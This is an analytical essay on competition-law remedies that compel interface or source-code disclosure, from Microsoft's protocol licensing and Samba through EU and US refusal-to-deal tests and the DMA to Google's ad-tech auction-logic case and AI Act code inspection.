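A company with €10 million in annual sales would have paid €298,000 a year for the information under the first offer, but paid a one-time fee of €10,000 under the last. The change from a percentage royalty to a fixed fee also mattered. Gore and van Rooijen (2021), in *Ex Post Assessment of European Competition Policy*, point out that a royalty raises the cost of every sale and so feeds into the prices customers pay, while a fixed fee does not. They also note that the courts did not settle whether Microsoft's terms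 had been reasonable until eight years after the original decision.

By then most of the original complainants had left the case. Microsoft had settled privately with Sun, the server company Novell, and a trade association representing several other rivals. When the court ruled, Samba was the only supplier of server software still pressing for the information. The first licensee under the European programme, Quest Software, signed in March 2007, but it was a long-standing Microsoft partner and made no competing server system. In 2008 the Commission noted that no company had yet taken a licence to develop such a system.

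### What Samba received

Tridgell had started the project in 1991, when he wanted to connect his PC to a server made by another company. He wrote a program that recorded the messages passing between machines and worked out the rules from them. The Samba team used the same technique on Windows networks for years. Their software let a computer running Linux, a free operating system, act as a file and print server for Windows PCs. IBM, Apple, Sun and Novell built it into their server products.

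Microsoft cited this success as evidence that competitors did not need its documents. The Commission concluded the opposite because Samba, after years of work, still could not run an Active Directory network. Both were partly right. Observation had been enough to reproduce the older and simpler functions, but it was slow, and Microsoft could undo the work by changing a protocol.

Even the October 2007 terms did not suit Samba. Its licence lets anyone copy and change the program without paying, and forbids including patented methods unless everyone who receives the code may use them freely. Samba therefore could not accept a patent royalty on each sale. The €10,000 fee was also a problem for small volunteer projects, which often had no budget.

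Neil Barrett, the expert the Commission had appointed to monitor Microsoft, brought the two sides together. According to Page and Childers, the talks sped up once Tridgell proposed that the engineers talk directly to each other, mostly without the lawyers. In December 2007 a non-profit body set up for the purpose paid the €10,000 and received the documentation on behalf of free-software developers. The developers had to keep the documents confidential but could publish code they wrote using them. The agreement included no patent licence, so they still had to avoid Microsoft's patented methods. Two months later Microsoft announced that it would publish the protocols of its main products.

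Samba 4.0, released in December 2012, was the first free program that could run an Active Directory network compatible with Microsoft's. Its developers thanked Microsoft for the documentation and for its engineers' help with testing. Samba 4.0 was the main product to result from Microsoft's duty to disclose, but it arrived eight years after that duty began in 2004. Samba had the documents for the last five of those years, so even a well-prepared rival needed a long time to turn them into a finished program.

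### Who gained from the access

The market figures show little sign that the remedy weakened Microsoft. Gore and van Rooijen compiled these shares of worldwide revenue for inexpensive servers, the category closest to work-group servers.

| Operating system | 2002 | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 59.7% | 68.1% | 72.1% |
| Linux | 10.4% | 22.0% | 13.6% |
| Unix | 19.1% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| NetWare (Novell) | 9.1% | 0.3% | not listed |

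The category includes servers that did other jobs. The 2019 figures also come from a different publication, so the fall in Linux's share after 2009 may partly reflect a different way of counting. Nor can the figures show how far Windows would have grown without the order. But disclosure is unlikely to have caused Linux's earlier rise, because Linux had already reached 21.6% in 2008, when Samba had only just received the documents. Linux was also considerably cheaper than the alternatives. Access came too late to save Novell's NetWare, which had led the market for file and print servers in the mid-1990s but was down to 0.8% by 2008.

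The figures do not support the fear of copying either. Page and Childers warned in 2008 that a free program that matched Microsoft's servers exactly would take over the market. Samba 4.0 could do the central job of a Microsoft directory server, yet seven years after its release Windows still had over 70% of revenue. Customers evidently paid for more than the protocols, or found switching too much trouble.

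The gains went mostly to companies whose products worked alongside Windows. By 2012 about 50 firms had signed protocol licences and about 90 commercial products used the protocols, including some from Cisco, Symantec and McAfee, according to an article by Microsoft's antitrust lawyer, David Heiner, that Gore and van Rooijen cite. Much of the use came after Microsoft had dropped the price and published the documents. Makers of storage devices and other equipment that ran Samba also benefited, as did customers who could mix Linux servers with Windows PCs. Better connections made both these products and Windows more useful to customers.

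Microsoft's stronger competition came from products and services that did not depend on the server protocols. Programs moved onto the web, where they ran in any browser, and phones with Apple's and Google's operating systems gave people another way to use them. Online services also took over much of the file storage and sharing that office servers had done. The American judgment's other terms may have helped by limiting Microsoft's power to keep rival browsers off new PCs while web companies were growing. If so, that is an argument for banning exclusion, but it is little evidence about the value of disclosing interfaces.

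### What made the access usable

IBM had 120 days from each product announcement to disclose its interfaces. Microsoft started with a backlog of undocumented protocols, some of which its staff had to reconstruct from old code. Documentation costs much less when engineers write it while designing the interface, so an order that covers future functions from the day of their release should be easier to meet than one that starts with ten years of neglected records. Rivals also fall less far behind under such an order.

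Courts and regulators then need a way to judge whether the documents are good enough. Page and Childers argue that the American test came close to demanding perfection, because every difficulty the committee's engineers met counted against Microsoft, even if no real developer would have encountered it. They would have judged Microsoft by how well it responded to developers who were building products, as a company does when it wants outsiders to write software for its system. That would have cost less and directed effort to the protocols people used. But in the first years there were hardly any licensees to respond to, perhaps partly because the documents were poor. Prototype testing makes sense at the start, when rivals cannot yet tell what is missing, and developers' complaints become a better guide once products are under way.

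Neither test works without a monitor who understands the technology. The American committee could read the source code and try out the documents, so it did not have to accept Microsoft's word that they were complete. In Europe the court annulled the Commission's appointment of a monitoring trustee because the trustee's powers went too far. The trustee, Barrett, stayed on in some form, though neither side's negotiators could fully explain how. His most valuable work was arranging the talks with Samba. An engineer may achieve more by finding out what a particular rival is missing than by only counting errors.

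The price of access determined who could use it. A royalty of a few per cent was a nuisance to a large company, but it ruled out free software, which had become the most important competitor by the time the terms were final. The Commission initially treated the price as a detail for Microsoft to propose, and the two sides argued over it for years. Setting the royalty in the original order would have been difficult, but leaving it open gave Microsoft a reason to propose a high one at first.

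The order's effect also depended on a competitor being ready to use the documents. Samba's engineers had been studying Windows networks for more than a decade when they received them, and they knew which questions to ask. Sun and Novell had commercial server products and far more money, but they had settled with Microsoft before the terms became attractive. Novell alone received $536 million in its settlement, and in 2011 it took NetWare off its product list.

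## When can a court or regulator compel access?

Europe and the United States both required Microsoft to disclose its protocols, but for different legal reasons. In Europe, the refusal to disclose was itself the violation. In the United States, nobody had proved that keeping the protocols secret was illegal, and the judge ordered disclosure to help repair the damage from other conduct that was illegal. American courts rarely condemn a refusal to deal with a rival, but they have much more freedom to order disclosure once they have found another violation. The Digital Markets Act adds a third route by imposing a duty that applies without any violation.

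The same example can test all three. Suppose a company controls the operating system on most phones and also makes an assistant that wakes when the user speaks its name. A rival assistant is in the phone's app store and works well once opened, but the company refuses to let it use the wake-word function.

### American law on refusing to deal

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolisation, leaves even a monopolist mostly free to choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company ended the arrangement, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding of monopolisation because the company had turned away profitable sales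 for no apparent reason except to hurt the rival.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004) kept this exception narrow. A customer of AT&T complained that Verizon, which had a statutory duty to share its local network, was filling its rivals' orders on worse terms than its own. The Court dismissed the antitrust claim and described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Read together, the two cases favour a plaintiff who can show that:

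1. the defendant has monopoly power;
2. it used to deal with the rival voluntarily and then stopped;
3. it gave up short-term profit by refusing, for instance by turning down its own retail price;
4. it already sells the product to others;
5. it has no valid business reason for the refusal.

The Court has not held that every factor is required, but the wake-word claim is weak on most of them. The company never offered the function to anyone, so there is no earlier dealing to compare with the refusal and no retail price for the company to turn down. It can also cite battery life or privacy as a business reason for refusing access.

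Another difficulty is that the company dominates phone operating systems, but its refusal hurts competition among assistants, where it may be far from a monopoly. In *Trinko* the Court required at least a dangerous probability of monopoly in the market where competition suffers. Hovenkamp, in a separate article on American monopoly law, treats such injuries in neighbouring markets as the one real gap in the statute. The rival could argue instead that the refusal protects the operating system itself, as Microsoft's campaign against Netscape protected Windows. It would then have to show that assistants might one day replace the operating system as the base for other programs.

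Some lower courts have used a more generous test, the essential-facilities doctrine. The leading version comes from a 1983 case in which the long-distance company MCI sued AT&T. It has four conditions:

1. a monopolist controls the facility;
2. a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denies access;
4. providing access is feasible.

This suits the wake word better, since no app maker can build its own always-on listening into someone else's operating system. But a judge might doubt that the function is essential to an assistant people can open with a tap. The doctrine's standing is also uncertain, because the Supreme Court declined in *Trinko* to either recognise or reject it. Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, thought it unclear whether later courts would read it as barring all antitrust access claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's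 *Competition and Monopoly* went further and concluded that liability for simple refusals to deal with competitors should play no meaningful part in enforcement. The department withdrew that report in May 2009.

The emphasis on earlier dealing would put a company that opened its wake word and later closed it in more legal danger than one that had never opened it. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that this could discourage firms from cooperating in the first place, and recommended giving little weight to whether a firm had dealt with the rival before.

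### What an American court can order after a violation

A company that has already lost an antitrust case is much less able to resist compelled access. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that followed a jury verdict against Google over the distribution of Android apps. The order required Google to let rival app stores offer the Play Store's catalogue of apps for three years, and to carry those rival stores inside the Play Store.

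Google objected that *Trinko* ruled out such forced sharing. The appeals court answered that *Trinko* concerned whether a refusal to deal is illegal, and did not limit what a court may order from a company already found liable. An access order needs only three things:

1. a proven antitrust violation;
2. a significant causal connection between that violation and the conduct the court orders or forbids;
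3. a reasonable method of removing the violation's consequences.

If a jury found that the phone company had illegally paid manufacturers not to install rival assistants, a judge could order it to share the wake word so that rivals could compete for the users those deals had kept them from reaching. The judge could do this even though withholding the wake word was lawful on its own. If the violation concerned only payments for games, its connection to the wake word would probably be too weak to justify such an order.

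The order against Google also addressed some practical objections to forced sharing. Google complained that it would have to design new products for its competitors, but the evidence showed that it could open the catalogue for under $1 million, using servers it already had. The order allowed Google to charge for security checks based on its actual costs. In any dispute over a technical restriction, Google had to prove that the restriction was strictly necessary for safety and security. A three-person technical committee, chosen the same way as Microsoft's, would hear such disputes first. Google's *Appendix* (2025), filed with its petition to the Supreme Court that October, records that in September the Ninth Circuit had refused to rehear the case. In November Google and Epic proposed a settlement with different terms.

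### The European tests

EU law prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and the EU courts also began cautiously. In *Magill* (1995), the Court of Justice found that television broadcasters had abused their dominant position by refusing to license their programme listings to a publisher who wanted to print a weekly guide to all the channels available in Ireland. The broadcasters were the only source of the listings, and no such guide existed.

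The Court was stricter in *Bronner* (1998), where a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The newspaper could reach readers by post or through shops, and its small circulation did not prove that nobody could afford a second network. *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that pharmaceutical companies had come to rely on, which divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales. The Court set out the conditions under which a copyright owner must license a competitor. The 2007 Microsoft judgment relaxed most of those conditions.

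The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), known as *Android Auto*, added a separate rule for platforms built for others to use. In every one of these cases the company can still defend itself by showing an objective justification. The other conditions differ considerably:

| | *Bronner* (1998) | *IMS Health* (2004) | Microsoft (2007) | *Android Auto* (2025) |
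|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | Use of infrastructure | A copyright licence | Interface information | Connection to a platform built for outside use |
| How much the rival needs it | It is indispensable | It is indispensable | The rival cannot stay a viable competitor without it | It makes the rival's product more attractive |
| Effect of refusal | Likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asked | Excludes all competition in a secondary market | Risks eliminating effective competition | Can hinder competition |
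| New product | No such condition | Refusal blocks a new product that customers want | Refusal limits technical development | No such condition |

The *Android Auto* case concerned JuicePass, an app that the energy company Enel launched in Italy in 2018 to help drivers find and reserve charging stations. Enel asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google gave developers templates for adapting their apps, but at first only for media and messaging. It refused Enel's request, later citing security and the resources needed to build a new template. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

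Google's main defence was that JuicePass did not need Android Auto. It pointed out that drivers were increasingly using JuicePass and that competing apps also managed without access (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025). This defence would have been strong under *Bronner*, as van der Heul and van de Pas (2025) explain when comparing the two tests in *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability*. The Court held that indispensability did not matter when the owner had developed a platform intending outsiders to use it. A refusal could be harmful even if the excluded app kept growing.

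The strict *Bronner* test protects property, freedom of contract and the incentive to invest. The Court did not think these reasons applied to an owner that had built its platform for others to use. Eubelius' *Shaping interoperability* notes that Google had already opened Android Auto to other developers, so outside access was part of the platform's business model. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Essential Facility Doctrine and Google Android Auto Case C-233/23* (2025) discusses earlier exceptions to *Bronner*, including one for a company that destroys its own infrastructure instead of sharing it.

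An owner can still refuse if the connection would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible. The lack of a template does not justify refusal, so the owner of a dominant platform may have to develop interoperability information that does not yet exist, according to Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025). The owner gets a reasonable period to do so and may charge an appropriate price, which depends on the developer's needs, the actual cost and the owner's right to benefit.

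The rival assistant would probably lose under *Bronner*, because people can open it by hand. Under the 2007 test, it would have to show that it could not remain a viable competitor without the wake word, which is arguable at best. Its case is much stronger under *Android Auto*, because phones depend on outside apps and a wake word would clearly make an assistant more attractive.

The company would reply that it built this function for its own assistant, so *Bronner* should govern it even if the rest of the phone is open. The judgment does not fully settle how finely a court may divide a platform, but Android Auto was not open to charging apps either, and the Court looked at the purpose of the platform as a whole. Even if the rival won that point, the authority would still have to show that the refusal could harm competition, as Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after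 the Android Auto ruling?* emphasises.

Like the American rule on earlier dealing, this test gives companies a reason to keep their platforms closed. A smart speaker that ran no outside apps would still fall under *Bronner*. Phone makers can hardly exclude outside apps to avoid the test, since few people would buy such a phone, but the maker of a new kind of device might. The European process is also slow. Italy's highest administrative court substantially confirmed the decision against Google only in October 2025, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision*, seven years after Enel launched the app.

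### The rule written in advance

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act drops most of these conditions. A provider of services or hardware is entitled to access if:

1. the Commission has designated the company as a gatekeeper and listed its operating system or virtual assistant;
2. the provider wants to interoperate with a hardware or software feature that the operating system or virtual assistant accesses or controls;
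3. the same feature is available to the gatekeeper's own services or hardware.

The gatekeeper must then provide "effective interoperability" free of charge. Nobody has to define a market, show that the feature is indispensable or prove that the refusal harms competition. The wake-word claim therefore succeeds easily if the phone's operating system is on the list. The Android order was based on this provision.

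The one defence in Article 6(7) lets the gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant or feature, provided it justifies them. The phone company could require a rival to process the wake word on the device, if it showed that constantly streaming sound off the device would endanger the system. It could not refuse access on the grounds that sharing would reduce its profits or that the rival was doing well without it. A general appeal to users' privacy is less certain to work, since the text protects the integrity of the product and privacy has its own legislation.

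The duty requires equal treatment, so a gatekeeper doesn't have to create a function that its own products lack. In that respect it is narrower than the duty in *Android Auto*, which can require a new template. A gatekeeper can also avoid sharing a feature by withholding it from its own products in Europe, as Apple did in 2024 when it delayed iPhone Mirroring there, citing the Act. If a gatekeeper did the same with a wake word, European users would get none from any company, which would satisfy the duty but do little for competition.

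### Copyright and secrets

A company may also claim to own the interface a rival wants to use. In Europe, copyright protects a program's code but not the ideas and principles behind its interfaces. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), World Programming had written its own program to run scripts made for SAS's statistical software, after studying how SAS's software behaved but without seeing its source code. The Court of Justice held that copyright in a program does not cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files, though the language and format might qualify for protection as separate works.

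American law is less settled. To build Android, Google copied about 11,500 lines of code that declared the names and structure of functions in Java, which Oracle had acquired when it bought Sun. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered these lines, then held that Google's copying was fair use. A developer who reuses an interface therefore has a good defence, but can't rely on a general rule that copyright doesn't cover interfaces.

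The EU's software directive also lets a lawful user decompile a program (reconstruct readable code from the version the computer runs). This is allowed only if it is indispensable for making an independently created program interoperate, the information is not already readily available, and the user decompiles only the necessary parts. The user cannot use the results in a program that copies the original's expression. A contract cannot take this right away. American courts have been more willing to enforce licence terms. In North Carolina, SAS won $79 million from World Programming for fraud and breach of its licence.

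Trade-secret law usually permits people to study a product they have lawfully acquired, so an interface that outsiders can observe is hard to keep secret. Secrecy also does not automatically defeat an access order. In the 2007 Microsoft case, the court assumed that the protocols deserved the same protection as intellectual property and upheld the order anyway. American courts have disagreed about how far patents justify a refusal. The U.S. Department of Justice contrasts two rulings. The first presumed that Kodak's wish to keep patented parts to itself was a valid reason for refusing, but let the plaintiffs rebut this by showing that the reason was a pretext. The later ruling gave Xerox almost complete freedom to refuse.

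Permission to study the interface is of little use to the rival assistant. Samba could imitate a Windows server because a PC would answer any machine that used the right protocol. A phone's operating system, however, checks which app is making a request and can reject the request even if it is written correctly. The rival therefore needs the company to grant it access, which copyright law does not require.

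### Whether sharing preserves the platform or weakens it

Hovenkamp begins his case for compelled interoperability with the advantages of size. In his example, a firm can make 100 units at $1 each, but a smaller output would cost more per unit. As a monopolist, it sells 70 units at $1.60. Breaking it up would leave two firms with higher unit costs, and their competitive price could exceed the monopoly price. If several firms instead shared the plant and competed to sell its output, customers could benefit from the low production cost without paying the monopoly mark-up.

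Hovenkamp's model is *Terminal Railroad* (1912). Twenty-four railways met at St. Louis, and one group controlled the bridges and terminals that traffic needed to cross the Mississippi. The Supreme Court left the group intact but made it admit every railway on equal terms. Hovenkamp thinks such orders work best where large scale lowers costs, where network effects are strong, or where many firms can use an asset at once, as they can a patent. The wake word fits the last description fairly well, since a second assistant can use it without taking anything from the first except some battery power and memory. Developers would also still have a single operating system to write for.

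He argues that interconnection achieved more than the regional break-up of AT&T, because many of the regional companies later merged with one another and even with AT&T. His argument is persuasive for the regional split, since companies in different regions hardly competed. It is less persuasive for the separation of Western Electric, which Watzinger and Schnitzer linked to a rise in patenting.

Hovenkamp also warns that too much sharing can make competitors alike. Securities clearing houses that were connected to each other eventually merged into one, but telephone companies kept competing on price and service after they had to let customers keep their numbers. A wake word is more like a telephone number, because assistants would still differ in what they do once activated.

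In *Trinko* the Supreme Court raised three objections to forced sharing: it may discourage the owner and the rival from investing, it makes courts set prices, and it makes competitors negotiate with each other, which could lead to collusion. The first objection is stronger when more of the investment's return comes from keeping rivals out. Suppose a phone maker spends 10 developing a wake word, which brings in 30 through phone sales and another 5 by favouring the company's own assistant. If sharing removed the 5, the company would still build it. But if phone sales brought in only 8, sharing would turn a profit of 3 into a loss of 2, and the company would not build it.

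The objection that access rules discourage investment is weak here, because phone sales probably matter more for a function of this kind. It was stronger for telephone networks, where Grajek and Röller found that access rules were associated with lower investment by incumbents. Access also hardly changes a rival's incentives, because the rival cannot build a wake word into another company's phone whatever the law requires. At most, access makes the rival less likely to build its own phone.

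The objection about prices has more support. Microsoft and the Commission argued for years over what "reasonable" meant, and *Android Auto* leaves "appropriate" payment equally undefined. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that one solution is to use the price the company already charges others, but a function the company has never sold has no such price. The order in Epic's case tied Google's security fee to actual costs, and Article 6(7) sets the price at zero. A zero price is simple and removes the need to negotiate over price, which also reduces the risk of collusion. It suits a function that costs little to share, but would be harder to defend if each use consumed a lot of the owner's computing power.

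Hovenkamp agreed with the Court on this point in 2005, when he wrote that only a legislature, and never antitrust law, should turn a company into a price-regulated supplier. In his later article, he still requires a proven violation before a court can act, but he is more confident that courts can manage access afterwards. He would let the parties bargain, with a judge or arbitrator stepping in if they can't agree, and he considers a standing technical committee premature. Microsoft's record suggests he is too optimistic, because there were hardly any licensees to bargain with in the early years.

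Even if the connection were free, a technical monitor would still have to investigate problems, such as why the rival's assistant activates half a second later than the company's own.

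## Does opening source code work as a remedy?

American judges refused to order either Microsoft or Google to publish source code, and the European Commission would not accept Windows code that Microsoft offered voluntarily. Publishing a platform's code might avoid disputes about slow or faulty access, because rivals could read the code to find out why their product lags, or run the program themselves.

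### The proposal to open Internet Explorer

The states that refused to settle with Microsoft wanted it to license Internet Explorer's source code to anyone for free, to take away what it had gained from its campaign against Netscape. If outsiders could adapt Internet Explorer to other operating systems, developers might write programs for the browser instead of for Windows.

Judge Kollar-Kotelly rejected the plan in 2002, and an appeals court upheld her decision in *Massachusetts v. Microsoft* (2004). Microsoft had illegally protected a monopoly in operating systems, and no finding of a browser monopoly had survived. The courts therefore reasoned that Microsoft had shielded Windows from threats, and that the remedy should let new threats emerge. Giving away the browser's code would mainly have helped particular competitors. The appeals court wanted conditions in which any number of competitors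 "may flourish (or not)" on the merits of their products.

The ruling also treated the licence as a "de facto divestiture", a point that Google (2025) used two decades later in its post-trial brief in the advertising case. A plaintiff who wants a structural remedy must show a closer link between the violation and the monopoly than one who wants a change in conduct. The comparison with a forced sale is only partly convincing, because a company that licenses its code to everyone can no longer exclude others from it but keeps the product, the customers and the engineers.

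Netscape's own code gives some idea of what a licence might have achieved. Netscape published it in 1998, and the developers who took it on soon decided to replace the part that draws web pages. They released a finished browser in 2002 and its successor, Firefox, in November 2004. Firefox then won many users from Internet Explorer. Published code can therefore support a serious competitor, but this one took years of work and used none of Microsoft's code.

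### Microsoft's offer of Windows code

In December 2005 the Commission threatened Microsoft with fines of up to €2 million a day because its protocol documentation was still inadequate. Microsoft responded in January 2006 by offering to license the source code behind the Windows server protocols. Its general counsel, Brad Smith, called the code the ultimate documentation. The Commission answered that code does not replace documentation, which is why programmers have to write it.

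The Commission's objection was sound, because source code shows what a program does but not which of its behaviors other programs depend on. Suppose a Windows server waits two seconds before repeating a failed request. A rival reading the code cannot tell whether other machines rely on that delay or an engineer picked it at random. A specification could settle this in one line by allowing any delay up to ten seconds. Without a specification, the rival has to test the possibilities or copy every detail.

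Reading the code also carried a legal risk. Microsoft's offer let licensees read the code but not publish it. A developer who had read it and later wrote a similar program might have to prove that they hadn't copied it. The risk was greatest for Samba, which published all its own code and so made comparison easy. The Commission still fined Microsoft in July 2006, despite the offer.

### What Google's auction logic decides

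When a reader opens a web page, the publisher's ad server chooses the advertisement for each empty space. The options come from the publisher's direct deals with advertisers and from bids on ad exchanges. Google owns both an ad server, DFP, and an exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges that handle display advertising on the open web, and had illegally tied DFP to AdX. One practice she condemned, Last Look, had let AdX see the best competing price before it bid.

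The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defined "final auction logic" as everything DFP uses to determine which ad wins a space and at what price. The definition covers adjusting bids, choosing between direct deals and exchange bids, calculating minimum prices, and coordinating several spaces on the same page.

Suppose a shoe company has bought 100,000 views for the month at a fixed price, and an exchange bids $4 per thousand views for a particular reader. If the shoe campaign is on schedule, the auction logic might set a minimum bid of $3, so the exchange wins and the shoe ad runs later. If the campaign is behind, the minimum might rise to $6, so the shoe ad appears. The publisher sees which ad won but not the calculation, so a small change to the formula could move a lot of business to AdX without any visible change in the rules. The Justice Department called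 AdX and the auction logic the two "chief weapons" of Google's unlawful campaign.

### How the government wanted to open it

The department asked for a sale of AdX, and for publication of the auction logic in these steps:

1. Google identifies the relevant parts of DFP within 30 days of the judgment.
2. The plaintiffs choose an independent administrator within 180 days.
3. Google publishes working code and documentation within two years of that choice, with a possible extension of one year. An Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code free of charge, and Google cannot revoke it.
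4. Google switches off its own version within 30 days of publication. DFP then sends every direct deal and exchange bid for open-web display space to whichever version of the published auction the publisher selects.

If the plaintiffs took the full 180 days, publication could come about 30 months after the judgment, or 42 months with the extension. According to ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank that criticised the proposals, an earlier version of the plan also required Google to provide the organisation hosting the code with DFP data that improved the auction logic.

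The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) argued that publication would show publishers how DFP chose ads and help new ad servers enter the market. It compared the plan to AT&T's free patent licences of 1956. That precedent supports the plan less than the brief suggests, because the licences did little for invention in telecommunications equipment, where Bell still controlled the customers. The auction code would also have been useful mainly in a market that Google dominated. The fourth step addressed this problem by removing Google's version and letting each publisher choose a replacement, so it mattered more to competition than publication alone.

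### How long the work would take

The government's software expert, Goranka Bjedov, estimated that Google could finish in 24 months by doing several parts of the work at once. Google's engineers had studied a similar project before the trial and estimated that it would take four years. The Department of Justice treated four years as an upper limit, with early versions available sooner, while Google described it as a minimum. Michael Racic, president of the industry group Prebid, thought six months would be enough. Prebid maintains open-source software that collects bids from several exchanges, and it had offered to administer the published auction.

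The witnesses did not all estimate the same project. Racic was thinking of a basic auction among exchange bids and had not discussed with the plaintiffs which functions their definition covered. Google's internal study included the choice between exchange bids and direct deals but left out many of the price calculations. A court that orders a company to publish "the code" for a function therefore has to decide where the function ends, which is hard when engineers never built it as a separate program. Arielle Garcia of the watchdog Check My Ads, quoted in the trade publication AdExchanger, thought the government had made its case harder by introducing the idea of a final auction logic.

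### Google's objections and its alternative

Google argued that the plan went beyond the violation. The government had introduced the term "final auction logic" only at the remedies stage, and the court had not found that secrecy about the logic harmed competition. Google also said that nobody had shown that the logic was an obstacle to new ad servers. James Avery, whose company Kevel makes an ad server, testified that the published auction would "not directly" help his customers.

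The technical objection was about the data the logic needs to weigh a direct deal against an exchange bid, which includes details of all the publisher's direct deals and every bid it received in the past seven days. Google's witness said that sending this data to a separate auction and processing it would add 15 to 45 minutes to a single ad request. The operator of an outside auction could perhaps prepare the data in advance, but would still need a constantly updated copy of confidential business records.

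Matthew Wheatland of the Daily Mail suggested that the published code could keep running inside DFP. Google's expert replied that the code in its present form would not work anywhere else, and that letting outsiders load altered versions into DFP would create security problems. If the code could run only on Google's systems, publishers would gain transparency but would still depend on Google.

Google also questioned who would maintain the code. Prebid had fewer than ten full-time engineers, while DFP handled about 8 million ad requests a second. Small publishers might have to pay a service provider to run the auction, and they would have 30 days to prepare before Google switched off its own version. At wikiHow, for example, the chief executive, the chief operating officer and one engineer handled advertising alongside their other work. The Department of Justice answered that publishers who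 wanted no changes could stay with a default version, and that wikiHow got 10–15% of its revenue from a licensing deal with Google.

As an alternative, Google offered publishers data and technical documents explaining how DFP selected ads, so that they could check its decisions. AdExchanger described this as a channel for requesting auction data. Google would also let publishers run the final auction in Prebid rather than DFP. The offer met much of the demand for transparency and gave publishers a record of what had happened to their own ad space, which source code could not provide. But Google would supply both the data and the explanation, so a publisher that suspected manipulation would need someone independent to confirm that they were complete.

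### Why the court refused

On 2 September 2026 Judge Brinkema rejected the sale of AdX, the publication of the auction logic and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. Her order grouped all three as structural remedies, according to the advertising news site PPC Land (2026). Her opinion became public on 16 September.

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, criticises the opinion but explains its reasoning on structural relief. The judge thought that separating Google's products would be too complex, and that sharing data and connecting the products to those of rivals would achieve the same purpose. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture for unlawful tying. She also faulted the plaintiffs for having no committed buyer, and thought AI might disrupt open-web advertising anyway. She did not think a structural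 remedy was justified merely to ensure that Google had no incentive to break the law again.

These reasons do not all apply equally to publishing code. Publication does not require a buyer, and Prebid was willing to act as administrator. The argument about tying applies only if publishing code amounts to a divestiture. The judge's view that lighter measures would achieve the same result is more persuasive here, because Google had already agreed to explain its auctions. Timing may also have mattered. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* reports that the judge said at closing arguments that behavioural remedies could go ahead during an appeal, while a divestiture would probably be harder to enforce.

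The court instead ordered Google to connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid and to send AdX's bids to rival ad servers in real time. The Department of Justice (2026) credited its trial team for Google's promise to disclose how its auctions worked and for Google's offers of data and technical support. The order will last six years, under a monitor and a technical committee. Montoya notes that the plaintiffs had asked for a fifteen-year order and that the judge rejected almost all the protections against retaliation that they proposed.

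The Justice Department and Google submitted a joint draft of the final judgment on 2 October. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reports that they disagreed about deadlines, the monitor's powers, rights to data and coverage outside the United States. They agreed that Google must build an adapter between AdX and Prebid. A copy of Prebid would qualify only if it included Google's published integration code and had not been altered in ways that forced Google to change its systems. Google would therefore publish code for the connection but keep the auction's code secret.

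The judge had not signed the draft by 6 October. The Justice Department praised the ruling but said it was reviewing its options. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* interpreted this as leaving the department room to appeal the judge's refusal to order a break-up. Google has said since April 2025 that it will appeal the finding that it broke the law.

### Inspection by regulators

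A regulator that only wants to know whether a program follows the law can read the code without giving it to competitors. This avoids the main commercial objection to disclosure, though the code could still leak.

The EU's AI Act gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, only as a last resort. Under Article 74, a national authority must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

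Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether the model complies, or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can request API access and source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

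Articles 74 and 92 both apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to start on the same date for most uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those requirements apply, there is no breach of them for an Article 74 inspector to find. Article 92 does not depend on them, because the duties of general-purpose model providers began in August 2025.

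The Digital Markets Act similarly lets the Commission demand access to a platform company's data and algorithms and require the company to explain them. That could help a monitor find out why a rival's assistant responds more slowly, for example whether the operating system gives the company's own assistant priority.

### Trade treaties that protect source code

Governments have also signed treaties that limit their power to demand code. The Trans-Pacific Partnership took effect among its remaining members in 2018, after the United States withdrew. It bars members from requiring access to foreign companies' source code as a condition for importing, selling or using their software. The rule covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. Its purpose was to stop governments from making companies hand over their technology in return for market access.

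The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extended the protection to algorithms expressed in source code, but it lets regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding if they safeguard it against unauthorised disclosure. A request like those under the AI Act would probably fit this exception. A rule requiring every company to file its code before selling a product would not, because it is not tied to a specific case.

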